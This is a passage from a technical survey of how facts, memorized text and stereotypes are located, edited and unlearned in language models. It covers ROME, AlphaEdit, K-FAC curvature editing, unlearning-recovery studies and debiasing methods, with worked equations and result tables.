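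From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed a sequence of steps. At the last token of the subject's name, each MLP block in the middle layers adds some of what the model has learned about the subject to the residual stream. These blocks can't select just the city, because in a GPT model nothing computed at "Needle" depends on the words that follow it, "is in downtown". Attention heads in the higher layers then copy the accumulated information to the last position, where it makes "Seattle" the likely next token.

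Some facts do not fit this sequence. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows". When the model completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, most of the effect came from "Madame", so the answer may have come from the French title alone. But averaged over many facts, the traces looked similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

In the recitation work described earlier, Huang and colleagues could transfer only one or two tokens of a memorized passage between models by copying a state. Many factual answers are no longer than that, so localization is more likely to work for facts than for passages. Even for facts, the evidence points to a range of layers rather than a single layer.

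### Rewriting one association

To test their account on the weights, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix so that a chosen subject retrieves a new property. If an MLP block's value vectors are the columns of a matrix $W$ and their coefficients form a vector $k$, the block's output is the weighted sum $Wk$. In ROME, the "key" is the whole vector $k$, the pattern of activity that a subject produces in the block.

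Suppose the block already stores many pairs of keys and outputs, which form the columns of $K$ and $V$. If $W$ is the best least-squares fit to those pairs, it satisfies

$$WKK^\top=VK^\top$$

The edit needs a matrix $\hat W$ that fits the old pairs as well as possible but sends one key $k_*$ exactly to a new output $v_*$. Adding this condition with a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$ gives

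$$\hat WKK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The formula for $\Lambda$ follows from requiring that the new matrix times $k_*$ equal $v_*$. The update is a column times a row, so all its rows are multiples of one vector, which is what "rank one" means. The matrix $C$, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text, records which patterns of activity are common, and its inverse reduces the update's effect on them.

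A block with two coefficients and two outputs shows the effect. Let the key for France be $(1,0)$ and the key for Italy $(1,1)$, and let the output $(1,0)$ mean Paris and $(0,1)$ mean Rome. The matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives the right capital for both. Now make the model give Rome as the capital of France. From the two keys,

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad C^{-1}k_*=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Lambda=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

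and therefore

$$\hat W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The key for France now produces $(0,1)$, which is Rome, and the key for Italy still produces $(0,1)$. Without the correction by $C$, the same edit would have changed Italy's output to $(-1,2)$, because the two keys overlap. A real layer handles far more subjects than it has dimensions, so any update disturbs some of them, and ROME can only keep the total disturbance small.

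In a real model, the key is an average over several short texts that end with the subject's name. An optimizer searches for the $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer while leaving its continuation of "[subject] is a" largely unchanged. Meng and colleagues tested 7,500 such edits on GPT-2 XL, one at a time, each replacing a true fact with a false one. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on practically all the original prompts and on 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote in response to a quite different prompt that he had invented the first vaccine. It still gave astronomy as the field of his fellow physicist Robert Millikan,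 an error it had made before the edit.

Rewording the prompt revived many of the recited passages that developers had tried to unlearn, but it rarely undid these edits to facts. However, an edit works in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's location does not change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's famous landmark. ROME also replaces a fact instead of deleting it, so a developer who wants to remove an address has to choose what the model will say instead. The edit also leaves a trace in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one pattern to identify the edited layer, and the changed matrix to identify the kind of relation edited. Publishing the edited weights could therefore help others find where the fact was changed.

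### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

On average, ROME worked best in the middle layers at the end of the subject's name, where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared tracing results with editing success for individual facts and found that the layer where tracing locates a fact does not predict the best layer to edit. Edits could succeed even in layers where tracing had found little effect. The two results are compatible, because a layer can be a good default for editing without being where any particular fact is stored.

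One explanation is that the residual stream is a running total, so a large enough addition at the subject's position can outweigh what the other layers contribute, if it comes before the attention heads read that position. ROME optimizes $v_*$ to change the final answer, so $v_*$ automatically compensates for the other layers. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can override a fact, but not that the layer stored it.

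This undermines the plan to find a fact and then delete it, at least in its simple form. An edit that overrides the old answer from another layer suppresses the fact but leaves the original contributions in the weights. If the developer instead deletes something that tracing identified in one layer, the neighbouring layers may still supply enough to recall the fact. Localization is still useful for removal, because deleting a fact, unlike overriding it, requires knowing where it is. But a changed answer doesn't prove that the developer found the right place, so they also have to test whether the old answer can be recovered.

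*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the locations of facts in a model stay stable when the developer trains it further to follow instructions. Developers can therefore trace facts in a base model and expect the resulting map to hold roughly for the chat model built on it, although the same doubts about what tracing shows still apply.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME handles one fact at a time. MEMIT, its successor, calculates the change for a whole batch of facts and spreads it across several layers, so it can insert thousands in one pass. Over repeated batches, the small disturbances accumulate. AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent this. It collects keys $K_0$ for knowledge that should stay as it is and computes a projection $P$ with $PK_0=0$. It then applies only updates of the form $\Delta P$:

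$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

Whatever $\Delta$ is, the block's output for the protected keys does not change. In a large matrix, almost no direction is completely unused, so in practice AlphaEdit works with directions that the protected keys barely use.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, repeated the original experiments and extended them. After 2,000 edits, Llama3-8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 99.3% of the edited prompts and 93.4% of their paraphrases, but its score on related facts that should not have changed fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys, which may not include the neighbours of an edited fact. Performance remained stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000. Heavy editing also harmed general abilities and made the model less likely to refuse unsafe requests.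 AlphaEdit's advantage over other methods was inconsistent across newer model families. Weight editing may suit a developer with a few hundred corrections, but removing a whole field of dangerous knowledge would require too many edits.

### Weights that few texts use

AlphaEdit writes into directions that ordinary text hardly uses. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, studied what a model has already put in such places during training. They sorted weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when someone shifts the weights slightly in a given direction. (Such a direction is a particular combination of weight changes, not a line in activation space.)

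For a single memorized passage, some directions have very high curvature, because a small change to the weights behind the passage ruins the recitation. Averaged over a whole dataset, however, those directions are nearly flat, and the steep directions are the ones that many texts share. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with curvature 100 for that passage and zero for the other 999. The average curvature of each such direction is 0.1. A direction that supports English grammar might have a curvature of only 5, but it has that curvature for all 1,000 passages, so its average is also 5.

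Calculating the curvature exactly for every pair of weights would be impossible in a large model. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation, K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which needs only the activations $a$ that enter a weight matrix and the gradients $g$ at its output:

$$F\approx G\otimes A,\qquad A=\mathbb E[aa^\top],\qquad G=\mathbb E[gg^\top]$$

$A$ describes which input patterns are common, and $G$ describes which changes in the output affect the model's predictions. The product $\otimes$ combines each entry of one with each entry of the other, as if the two were unrelated. The next step is to find the eigenvectors of both matrices. These are perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that gives its strength. If $G$ has eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and $A$ has eigenvectors $v_j$ with eigenvalues $\mu_j$, the weight matrix splits into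 simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^\top,\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^\top Wv_j$$

The estimated curvature of a piece is $\lambda_i\mu_j$. A piece that responds to a common input pattern with $\mu=10$ and affects the output with $\lambda=2$ scores 20. With a rare input pattern of $\mu=0.1$, it would score 0.2. The edit ranks the pieces by this score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

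Merullo and colleagues estimated $A$ and $G$ from about 20 million tokens. They edited three MLP blocks of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, and kept 60% of the total curvature. They changed only the matrices that compute the coefficients, not the value vectors, so the edit altered what the blocks respond to. For comparison, they tested BalancedSubnet, which uses a forget set and a retain set to learn which individual MLP weights to switch off. They also tried a plain singular value decomposition (SVD), which removes the weakest pieces of a matrix without using any data.

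| Method | Training text recited exactly | Unseen quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The quotations were famous sayings that none of the methods had used as examples. BalancedSubnet worked well on the kind of text in its forget set but left most quotations intact. On many memorized prompts, it also made the model repeat the word "measure" over and over. The K-FAC edit also worked on the quotations because it targeted rarely used weights in general, although Merullo and colleagues used memorized passages to decide which layers to edit. It also held up better under shifted prompts than the unlearning methods Huang and colleagues tested, with the average exact match rising only from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

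SVD did nearly as well as K-FAC in the 7-billion-parameter model, so the edit's success is not strong evidence for the theory of curvature. K-FAC had a clearer lead in a 1-billion-parameter model, which recited 27.7% of quotations after the K-FAC edit and 39.6% after the SVD edit. Better evidence comes from activations that Merullo and colleagues measured before any edit. At the input of one MLP block, the flattest half of the directions was 23% more active on memorized text than on other text, while the steepest tenth was 26% more active on the other text. SVD gave no such consistent ordering.

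After the K-FAC edit, different abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Kind of task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Exact recitation | 3–16% |

TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, gives the cleanest comparison because the model answered the questions both with and without a relevant encyclopaedia article. Editing the model lowered its score from 76.0% to 72.0% with the article and from 78.0% to 64.8% without it. The edited model could still find an answer in a text but had lost some of what it could recall unaided. In one arithmetic problem, it wrote out the same reasoning as the original model and reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

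Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% relative to the original on which person heads a company, but changed by only a few points on common relations, such as a country's largest city. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data. The pattern fits the averaging argument. A model uses the association between France and Paris in many texts, so the weights behind it look more like shared machinery. The head of a small company may appear in only a handful of documents, much like a memorized passage.

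The K-FAC edit does not show that facts and recited passages have the same mechanism, because it groups weights by how rarely the model uses them, and two rarely used parts of a network need not have anything else in common. BalancedSubnet reduced recitation of the kind of text it targets to 6.0%, but lowered the score on TriviaQA questions answered without the article only from 78.0% to 76.6%. A method can therefore suppress many recited passages and leave most facts alone. K-FAC is a poor choice for a developer who wants to stop a model from reciting novels but needs it to remember obscure facts.

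None of the tasks that Merullo and colleagues report measures stereotypes or toxicity. The edited model resolved ambiguous pronouns almost as well as before, but that task tests comprehension. If thousands of ordinary sentences teach a model to associate doctors with men, the averaging argument predicts that the association would look steep and survive the edit, but these results don't show whether it does. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have removed the recited passages completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

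### Facts that return after unlearning

Developers usually make a model unlearn a fact by training it on particular questions or documents, but users can ask about the fact in any form. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) measured how far the forgetting spreads. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from published papers, using formats such as multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank, then unlearned one set and tested both. With OLMo-3-7B and 170 claims from computer science, exact answers fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on the unlearned questions. They fell only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other questions, so the model had kept nearly all the claims.

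In some tests, forgetting extended to questions not used in training. With Llama-3-8B and medical claims, one method reduced exact answers from 71.9% to 26.7% on the training questions and from 56.5% to 15.4% on the others. However, the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, also fell from 64.8% to 47.3%, so some of this forgetting was probably general damage.

Conversely, a model can seem to have forgotten a fact on every test question, yet recall it when someone changes the prompt. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, applied six unlearning methods to three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without changing the weights after unlearning, they altered the prompt to emphasize words that had mattered for the right answer. On average, this recovered 30.7% of the forgotten answers about the Harry Potter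 books, 51.2% of those about news articles and 54.4% of those about hazardous biology. Sampling many answers to the original prompt recovered 15.3%, 33.8% and 31.3%, respectively.

Luck must account for some of the recovered answers, because each question allowed several attempts with different words emphasized and the biology questions were multiple choice. But emphasis also recovered far more answers than repeated sampling did on the news and book questions, which were not multiple choice. The unlearning had weakened the link between question and answer but left at least part of it intact. When Zhang and colleagues trained for longer to study the damage that stronger unlearning can do, the models began to produce irrelevant or meaningless text. They call this a dilemma, because the methods they tested either left many answers recoverable or damaged the model.

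Brief retraining shows the same pattern. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested scientific abstracts, program code and mathematics instead of single facts. After a hundred successive unlearning requests, a 6-billion-parameter model correctly predicted only 16.8% of the tokens in the forgotten text, down from 78.9%. A short period of further training raised this to 80.8%, which is above the original figure, so some of the recovery must have been new learning. With much harsher unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten text stayed near zero even after retraining, but so did accuracy on the text the model was supposed to keep, which means the model had lost almost everything and not just the targeted text.

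To rule out new learning, an evaluator has to retrain on different facts from those in the test. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, the source of the 88% figure given earlier. They chose facts that reveal nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearned all of them. Then they retrained the model on some and tested it on the rest. They expressed the result as a ratio:

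$$\text{Recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

A retrained model cannot work out the year of one event from the year of another, so any accuracy well above guessing must come from information still in the weights. The 88% was a lower limit for facts from the original training across all three unlearning methods. On the set of historical dates, retraining recovered many of the answers even when Deeb and Roger unlearned so strongly that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

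Their fourth dataset, of invented people with random years of birth, gave a different result. They taught the model these facts by fine-tuning before unlearning them. In an early version of the paper, the model recovered these facts too, but a reviewer's question led Deeb and Roger to discover that some names appeared twice with different birthdays. After they corrected the data, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods but remained high for RMU, which disturbs a model's activations on the unwanted topic. The questions had four options, and a model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best, so a rate below 35% is little evidence that the model retained the information.

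The retraining test can detect hidden birthdays. In a separate experiment, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers and restricted the unlearning to the second half, so the information had to still be there. Retraining raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. The low recovery in the corrected dataset therefore suggests that two of the methods removed most of the birthdays. Deeb and Roger suspect this is because fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which are easy to reverse. But the birthdays were also random and unconnected to anything else the model had learned, which could also explain their removal, and one dataset can't separate the two explanations. Either way, a method that passes a test on invented people may still fail on facts that a model learned during its original training.

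## Stereotypes: associations that share machinery with legitimate knowledge

Unlike an invented birthday, a stereotype is tied to much else that a model has learned. The information about men and women that makes the model more likely to use "he" for a doctor also helps it identify names that usually belong to women and correctly answer whether most nurses are women. There is no offending document to put in the forget set and no wrong answer to delete, so a developer has to weaken the link between doctors and men while preserving these other abilities.

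### Measuring a lean

Researchers first need a number for the lean. One option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the distribution $P$ of a model's answers with a reference distribution $R$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R)=\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $c$. Suppose a model labels doctors male 80% of the time and female 20% of the time, and the reference is an even split. Then

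$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}=0.376-0.183=0.193$$

If an intervention moves the model to 75% and 25%, the divergence drops by 32%, to 0.131, although only one answer in twenty changes. Percentage reductions in KL can therefore make the change in behaviour seem much larger than it is.

The choice of reference matters just as much. In a country where 80% of doctors are men, a model that treats doctors as male 80% of the time would score zero against employment figures but not against an even split. A developer who chooses the even split is assuming that a doctor's sex should play no part in the answer, while one who chooses employment figures is assuming that the model should match the world. Nothing inside the network can settle which is right, so the developer has to decide what counts as a stereotype before looking for one.

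Many studies use StereoSet, a collection of sentences that differ in one word or phrase. *BIASEDIT* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which girls "tend to be more soft than boys" in the stereotypical version, "more determined" in the opposite version and "more fish" in a meaningless one. The stereotype score is the share of cases in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence a higher probability than its opposite, and 50% counts as neutral. The score doesn't measure the size of the difference, so a model that gives every stereotype a slightly higher probability scores 100%. A broken model that chooses at random scores 50%, so researchers also report how often the model gives a meaningful sentence a higher probability than the meaningless one.

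### Conflicting maps

In 2020, Vig and colleagues compared the probabilities GPT-2 gave to "he" and "she" after "The nurse said that", and traced the model's gender bias to a small subset of neurons and attention heads. Later studies have located stereotypes in several different places.

Xu and colleagues adapted the causal tracing that Meng and colleagues had used for facts. They added noise to the word that names the group, such as "girls", and measured how much restoring each state brought back the gap between the stereotypical sentence and its opposite. In GPT-2 medium, the MLP blocks of the lower layers had much more effect than the attention heads. For gender, the effect peaked at layer 5 of 24. In the upper layers, the state just before the stereotypical word became important.

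In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) used 2,000 sentences like "The nurse is a woman" to rank Llama-7B's attention heads by their contribution to gender bias in two ways. When they scored each head by how much its output directly raised the probability of the gendered word, nearly all of the top 20 were in layers 15 to 31. When they switched off each head and measured how much the bias fell, the top 20 were spread across all the layers. Only four heads appeared on both lists.

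They also examined individual neurons on two sentences. One neuron in layer 11 has a value vector that promotes "herself", "woman" and "actress" and makes "himself" and "male" less likely. Its coefficient was 0.15 for "The nurse is a" and −0.04 for "The guard is a". A negative coefficient reverses the vector's effect, so the same neuron promotes "woman" in the first sentence and "man" in the second. Nothing in such a vector is specific to occupations. It would probably also promote "woman" after "The queen is a", in which case deleting it would weaken a correct answer along with the stereotype.

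Some of the neurons that ranked highest for gender bias had little to do with gender. Two neurons in layer 2 respond to the marker at the start of every text. When Yu and Ananiadou set both to zero, the model's accuracy fell from 63.5% to 31.5% on reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% on arithmetic. A model needs some of the same parts to produce any answer, stereotyped or not, so a search for the parts that contribute to a stereotyped answer will also find those shared parts.

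Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, searched for connections between components rather than the components. They prompted GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2 with phrases such as "Afghan people are so", and made a second version of each prompt by replacing the nationality with one that showed no measurable bias. They then estimated how much the answer to the original prompt would change if a given connection carried the signal from the second version. The important connections clustered in layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 Small, and in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31 in Llama-2.

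The ablations support only a weak version of their claim that the bias is highly localized. To cut their bias measure by 90%, they had to disable the top 40% of connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and 60% in GPT-2 Large. The measure adds up the probability of positive words (or male words, in the gender tests) among the ten most likely continuations, without subtracting the probability of negative or female words. Any damage that makes the model less likely to produce positive words therefore counts as a reduction in bias.

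The connections were also unstable. "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so" depended on almost entirely different sets of connections. For gender, however, the important connections largely overlapped between a sentence about a doctor's mistake and one about a doctor's miracle. Further training on Shakespeare, which was unrelated to the test sentences, noticeably changed the important connections for nationality. By contrast, the locations of facts stay fairly stable when developers train a model further to follow instructions, though that finding comes from different methods.

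### How much the instruments explain

Much of the disagreement about layers probably comes from the tools. Yu and Ananiadou's two rankings shared only four heads out of twenty, even though both used the same model and sentences. Restoring an early state at a damaged word, such as "girls", repairs the damage near its source, so early layers look important. A score for direct effects on the output favours late layers, because early components affect the output mostly through later ones.

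The results are consistent with a single route, in which lower layers add a gender association at the word "nurse", attention heads in the middle layers carry it to the end of the prompt, and later layers turn it into "woman". Yu and Ananiadou point out that other researchers have described a similar route for facts. If the two routes are alike, a stereotype and a fact may differ less in where the model processes them than in how many other things depend on the same components.

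The tools explain less of the instability that Chandna and colleagues found. They used the same method for gender and nationality bias and found a large overlap between sentences for gender, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the small overlap for nationality. One possible reason for the difference is that their two nationality prompts differ in length and opening, while the two gender prompts have the same structure.

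Probes add another source of error. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a classifier to tell stereotypical from anti-stereotypical sentences using the output of the attention heads, with about 73% accuracy on GPT-2 Small and 80% on Llama 3.2 1B. Removing roughly 5% of the neurons from the classifier's input reduced its accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza switched off the most influential neurons in the models, the average stereotype score fell only from 55.97% to 55.85% in GPT-2 Small and from 58.22% to 57.68% in Llama.

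D'Souza suggests that many neurons contribute to the direction that represents the stereotype, so the remaining ones still carry it. A simpler possibility is that the probe learned which words tend to appear in stereotypes, such as "soft", without detecting any link in the model between those words and a group. A classifier given only GPT-2's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was also about 73% accurate.

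### What else breaks

Chandna and colleagues also tested how disrupting the most important connections affects other abilities. In GPT-2 Small, this reduced nationality bias by 36%, but performance fell by 20% on recognising names of people, places and organisations, and by 23% on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The model may process "Afghan" less well simply because it has become worse at handling names of this kind. Reducing gender bias in the same model by 22% lowered performance on each task by less than 3%.

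The pattern was different in Llama-2. Reducing nationality bias by 9% had almost no effect on name recognition, while reducing gender bias by 29% lowered it by about 6%. In GPT-2 Large, one of the interventions increased nationality bias. These results show that stereotypes and ordinary language skills can share connections, but not that one kind of stereotype is always more entangled with those skills than another.

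Yu and Ananiadou tried to avoid the shared parts. They started with 150 neurons that seemed important for gender, excluded any that worked mainly at the start marker, then tested how each remaining neuron affected gender bias and arithmetic. They switched off the 50 with the best results. In Llama-7B, this left reading comprehension and arithmetic practically unchanged, and the difference between male and female versions of a set of test sentences fell from 0.95 to 0.81. Another selection method reduced the difference to 0.73, but arithmetic accuracy fell to 2%. In Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, choosing the neurons with the largest coefficients reduced the difference from 1.16 to 0.13 but left the model unable to do any of the arithmetic. A low bias score alone doesn't show that the method worked, because a model that can no longer use a sentence's meaning will not treat men and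 women differently.

### Names, jobs and degrees

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether a model can lose its stereotypes about professions and still recognise the group that a name suggests, a control that most of these studies lack. Their main experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model from Google.

Each prompt listed eight words, either names or professions, and the model had to write one label after each. The race labels were Black, White, Asian and Hispanic, and the gender labels were male and female. The 400 names came from a dataset that supplied the correct labels, with 50 names for each combination of race and gender. The 41 professions, such as nurse, sheriff and engineer, have no correct race or gender, so Shan and Mueller compared the model's labels with an even split. Because the prompt forces a choice, even a model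 that would never mention a sheriff's race in ordinary writing has to pick one.

They looked for the parts to switch off with a sparse autoencoder. This is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property, which a single neuron rarely does. They selected features in several ways, always taking the top 100 in each layer. Attribution estimates how much a feature $f$ contributes to the model's answer $y$:

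$$\text{IE}=\log p(y\mid f)-\log p(y\mid f=0)$$

Correlation selects features that are active whenever a particular group label is present, whether or not they affect the answer. Shan and Mueller also tried the features on both lists. They then set the chosen features to zero and repeated the tests. Before any change, the model labelled 94.9% of names correctly for race and 87.3% for gender.

| Task that supplied the features | Selection | Name accuracy afterwards | Change in profession bias (KL) |
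|---|---|---|---|
| Race of names | Attribution | 92.9% | −34% |
| Race of names | Correlation | 95.2% | +24% |
| Race of names | On both lists | 95.1% | +96% |
| Race of professions | Attribution | 94.3% | −23% |
| Race of professions | Correlation | 81.1% | +11% |
| Gender of names | Attribution | 88.0% | −6% |
| Gender of professions | Attribution | 87.3% | −3.5% |

In the best case, racial stereotyping of professions fell by a third, while the model's accuracy at recognizing names fell by two percentage points. This is good evidence that stereotyping can be at least partly separated from name recognition. But removing the features that correlate with a racial label increased the stereotyping, and in one case it also badly damaged name recognition. Deleting everything that encodes a group is therefore the wrong way to change how the model uses that information.

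The effect on gender was small. A 6% fall in KL would move a profession from 80% male and 20% female to about 79% and 21%. Most professions did not change, and the average fell because of a few, such as cook and CEO. Racial stereotyping fell for engineers, developers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

The most influential features are hard to interpret. They respond to dates, technical terms and program code, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller think that formal language acts as a stand-in for competence, which the model associates with certain groups. The features might also just help the model fill in a list in the required format. Removing the attribution features for the gender of professions increased the perplexity of the model's output by 70.5%, which suggests some general disruption. The increase was only 3.4% for the best race result, which is therefore harder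 to explain by general disruption.

A more serious limit is that the separation between stereotype and recognition depended on the format of the question. When the model had to write the label before the word, every race ablation increased racial bias and reduced accuracy on names. The results also varied with model size. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma, attribution reduced gender bias by about 24% and racial bias by less than 4%, whereas in the larger model it reduced racial bias more than gender bias.

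Shan and Mueller got more encouraging results on WinoGender, a set of 720 ordinary sentences in which the model has to work out who a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun contradicts the stereotype for the occupation. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and on the whole set from 78.5% to 81.4%. The method of selecting features made little difference here, since every method reached at least 78.3% on the 240 sentences.

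Shan and Mueller also asked the model which level of education each profession requires. They compared its answers with US employment data, because teachers and janitors really do differ in their qualifications. Removing attribution features increased the divergence from these data by 75.5%, because the model lost the information that distinguishes one profession from another and defaulted to the most common answer. For teachers, it had answered "Bachelor" 75% of the time and "Master" 25% of the time, and now it always answered "Bachelor". For counsellors, its answers went from mostly "Master" to 86% "Bachelor" and 14% "High school".

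This result raises a doubt about the successes, because removing a model's knowledge of what distinguishes professions counts as damage when the reference is employment data but can count as less bias when the reference is an even split, provided that the model's default answer is fairly balanced. Correlation features seemed to work better for education, reducing divergence by 31%, but part of that gain may come only from the model spreading its answers more evenly. The model had always answered "Doctoral" for lawyers. After the ablation, it answered "Doctoral" 43% of the time and "Bachelor" 29% of the time, even though lawyers in the United States normally need a postgraduate law degree.

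### Editing a stereotype like a fact

A developer might instead treat a stereotype as a false belief and correct it with the weight-editing methods that work for facts. *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven editing methods on Llama-2-7B. Where the model preferred the stereotypical version of a StereoSet sentence, it was edited to prefer the anti-stereotypical one. One of the methods, ROME, succeeded in 95.8% of edits made one at a time and barely changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts.

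The edits did not extend far beyond the edited sentence. Yan and colleagues wrote three paraphrases of each version and checked whether every paraphrase of the new sentence was more probable than every paraphrase of the stereotypical one. After ROME, this was true for only 4.95% of edits. The test is very strict because an edit fails if even one of at least nine comparisons fails. If the comparisons were independent, a model that got 72% of them right would pass about 5% of the time. Some paraphrases are also less probable than others for reasons unrelated to bias.

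Even so, stereotypes differ from facts in having no fixed answer. When someone edits a model to place the Space Needle in another city, the new answer is one or two tokens, and only the wording of the question varies. The edited part of Yan and colleagues' sentences averaged about ten tokens, and the same idea could be worded in many other ways. ROME makes one wording more probable, which is enough to change a city but not an attitude towards a group.

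Repeated edits did worse. After several hundred, the success rate of every method that changes the weights had fallen to about 40%, even on sentences already edited, compared with 50% for choosing between the two versions at random. ROME brought the score on CrowS-Pairs, another set of stereotype pairs, from 66.9% to 47.5%, close to neutral. But accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per question, fell from 69.1% to 50.1%, which is chance level, so the bias score may reflect damage to the model more than a reduction in bias. SERAC, which stores corrections in a separate memory, kept a success rate of nearly 100% on edited sentences. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so it suppresses the stereotype without removing it.

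Xu and colleagues designed their method, BiasEdit, for stereotypes from the start. Small auxiliary networks learn to calculate weight changes that make the two versions of a sentence equally probable. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_a)+\mathrm{KL}(P_a\,\|\,P_s)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_r$$

where $P_s$ and $P_a$ are the edited model's predictions for the stereotypical and the opposite sentence. The first two terms treat the versions symmetrically, so the method does not simply replace one stereotype with its reverse. The retention term $\mathcal L_r$ keeps the model's predictions for the meaningless sentence as they were. In Llama3-8B, the gender stereotype score fell from 72.3% to 49.2% and the race score from 65.0% to 53.5%. The share of cases in which the model preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one fell by 13 and 12 points, respectively, so the edit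 was far from free. Without the retention term, the damage was much worse. In GPT-2 medium, that share fell by 52 points in the gender test instead of 9.

Xu and colleagues traced the bias mainly to the lower layers, but editing the upper layers harmed the models less. They suggest this is because a change low in the network spreads through all the layers above it. As with facts, the best place to change an association is not necessarily where tracing finds it.

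They also tested whether the edit extends to synonyms by replacing the stereotypical and opposite words with alternatives from a thesaurus. In the unedited Llama3-8B, the gender score was 72.3% with the original words and 45.4% with synonyms. A large part of what StereoSet measures may therefore be a preference for particular words, although some of the automatic synonyms were probably unnatural. In Mistral-7B, the edit moved the gender score on synonyms from 48.2% to 58.2%, away from neutral, so an edit can balance the sentences in a benchmark and still make the model's treatment of similar sentences worse.

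### Sparing the true facts about groups

A model that treats "mom" and "dad" identically in every sentence will also treat them as equally likely to give birth. *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Fairness Stamp to avoid this. The method represents each stereotype as a triplet of subject, relation and object, such as "Mom", "is more likely to" and "take care of the child". It finds the layer that contributes most to the biased prediction and adds a small network beside that layer's MLP block. Training changes only this network. It brings the probabilities for the two groups together on the chosen stereotypes, while penalties discourage changes to the model's other predictions about the same prompts and groups.

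Chen and colleagues tested the debiased model on paraphrased stereotypes and on true statements about groups, which it should still complete as before. For BERT, a small Google model from 2018 that fills in missing words, the gender stereotype score fell from 60.3% to 51.2%, and the score on paraphrases fell from 59.2% to 50.8%. The model kept 95.8% of its answers to the true statements. With eight other debiasing methods, it kept between 58% and 88%. With ROME, it kept 97.2%, but the stereotypes hardly decreased.

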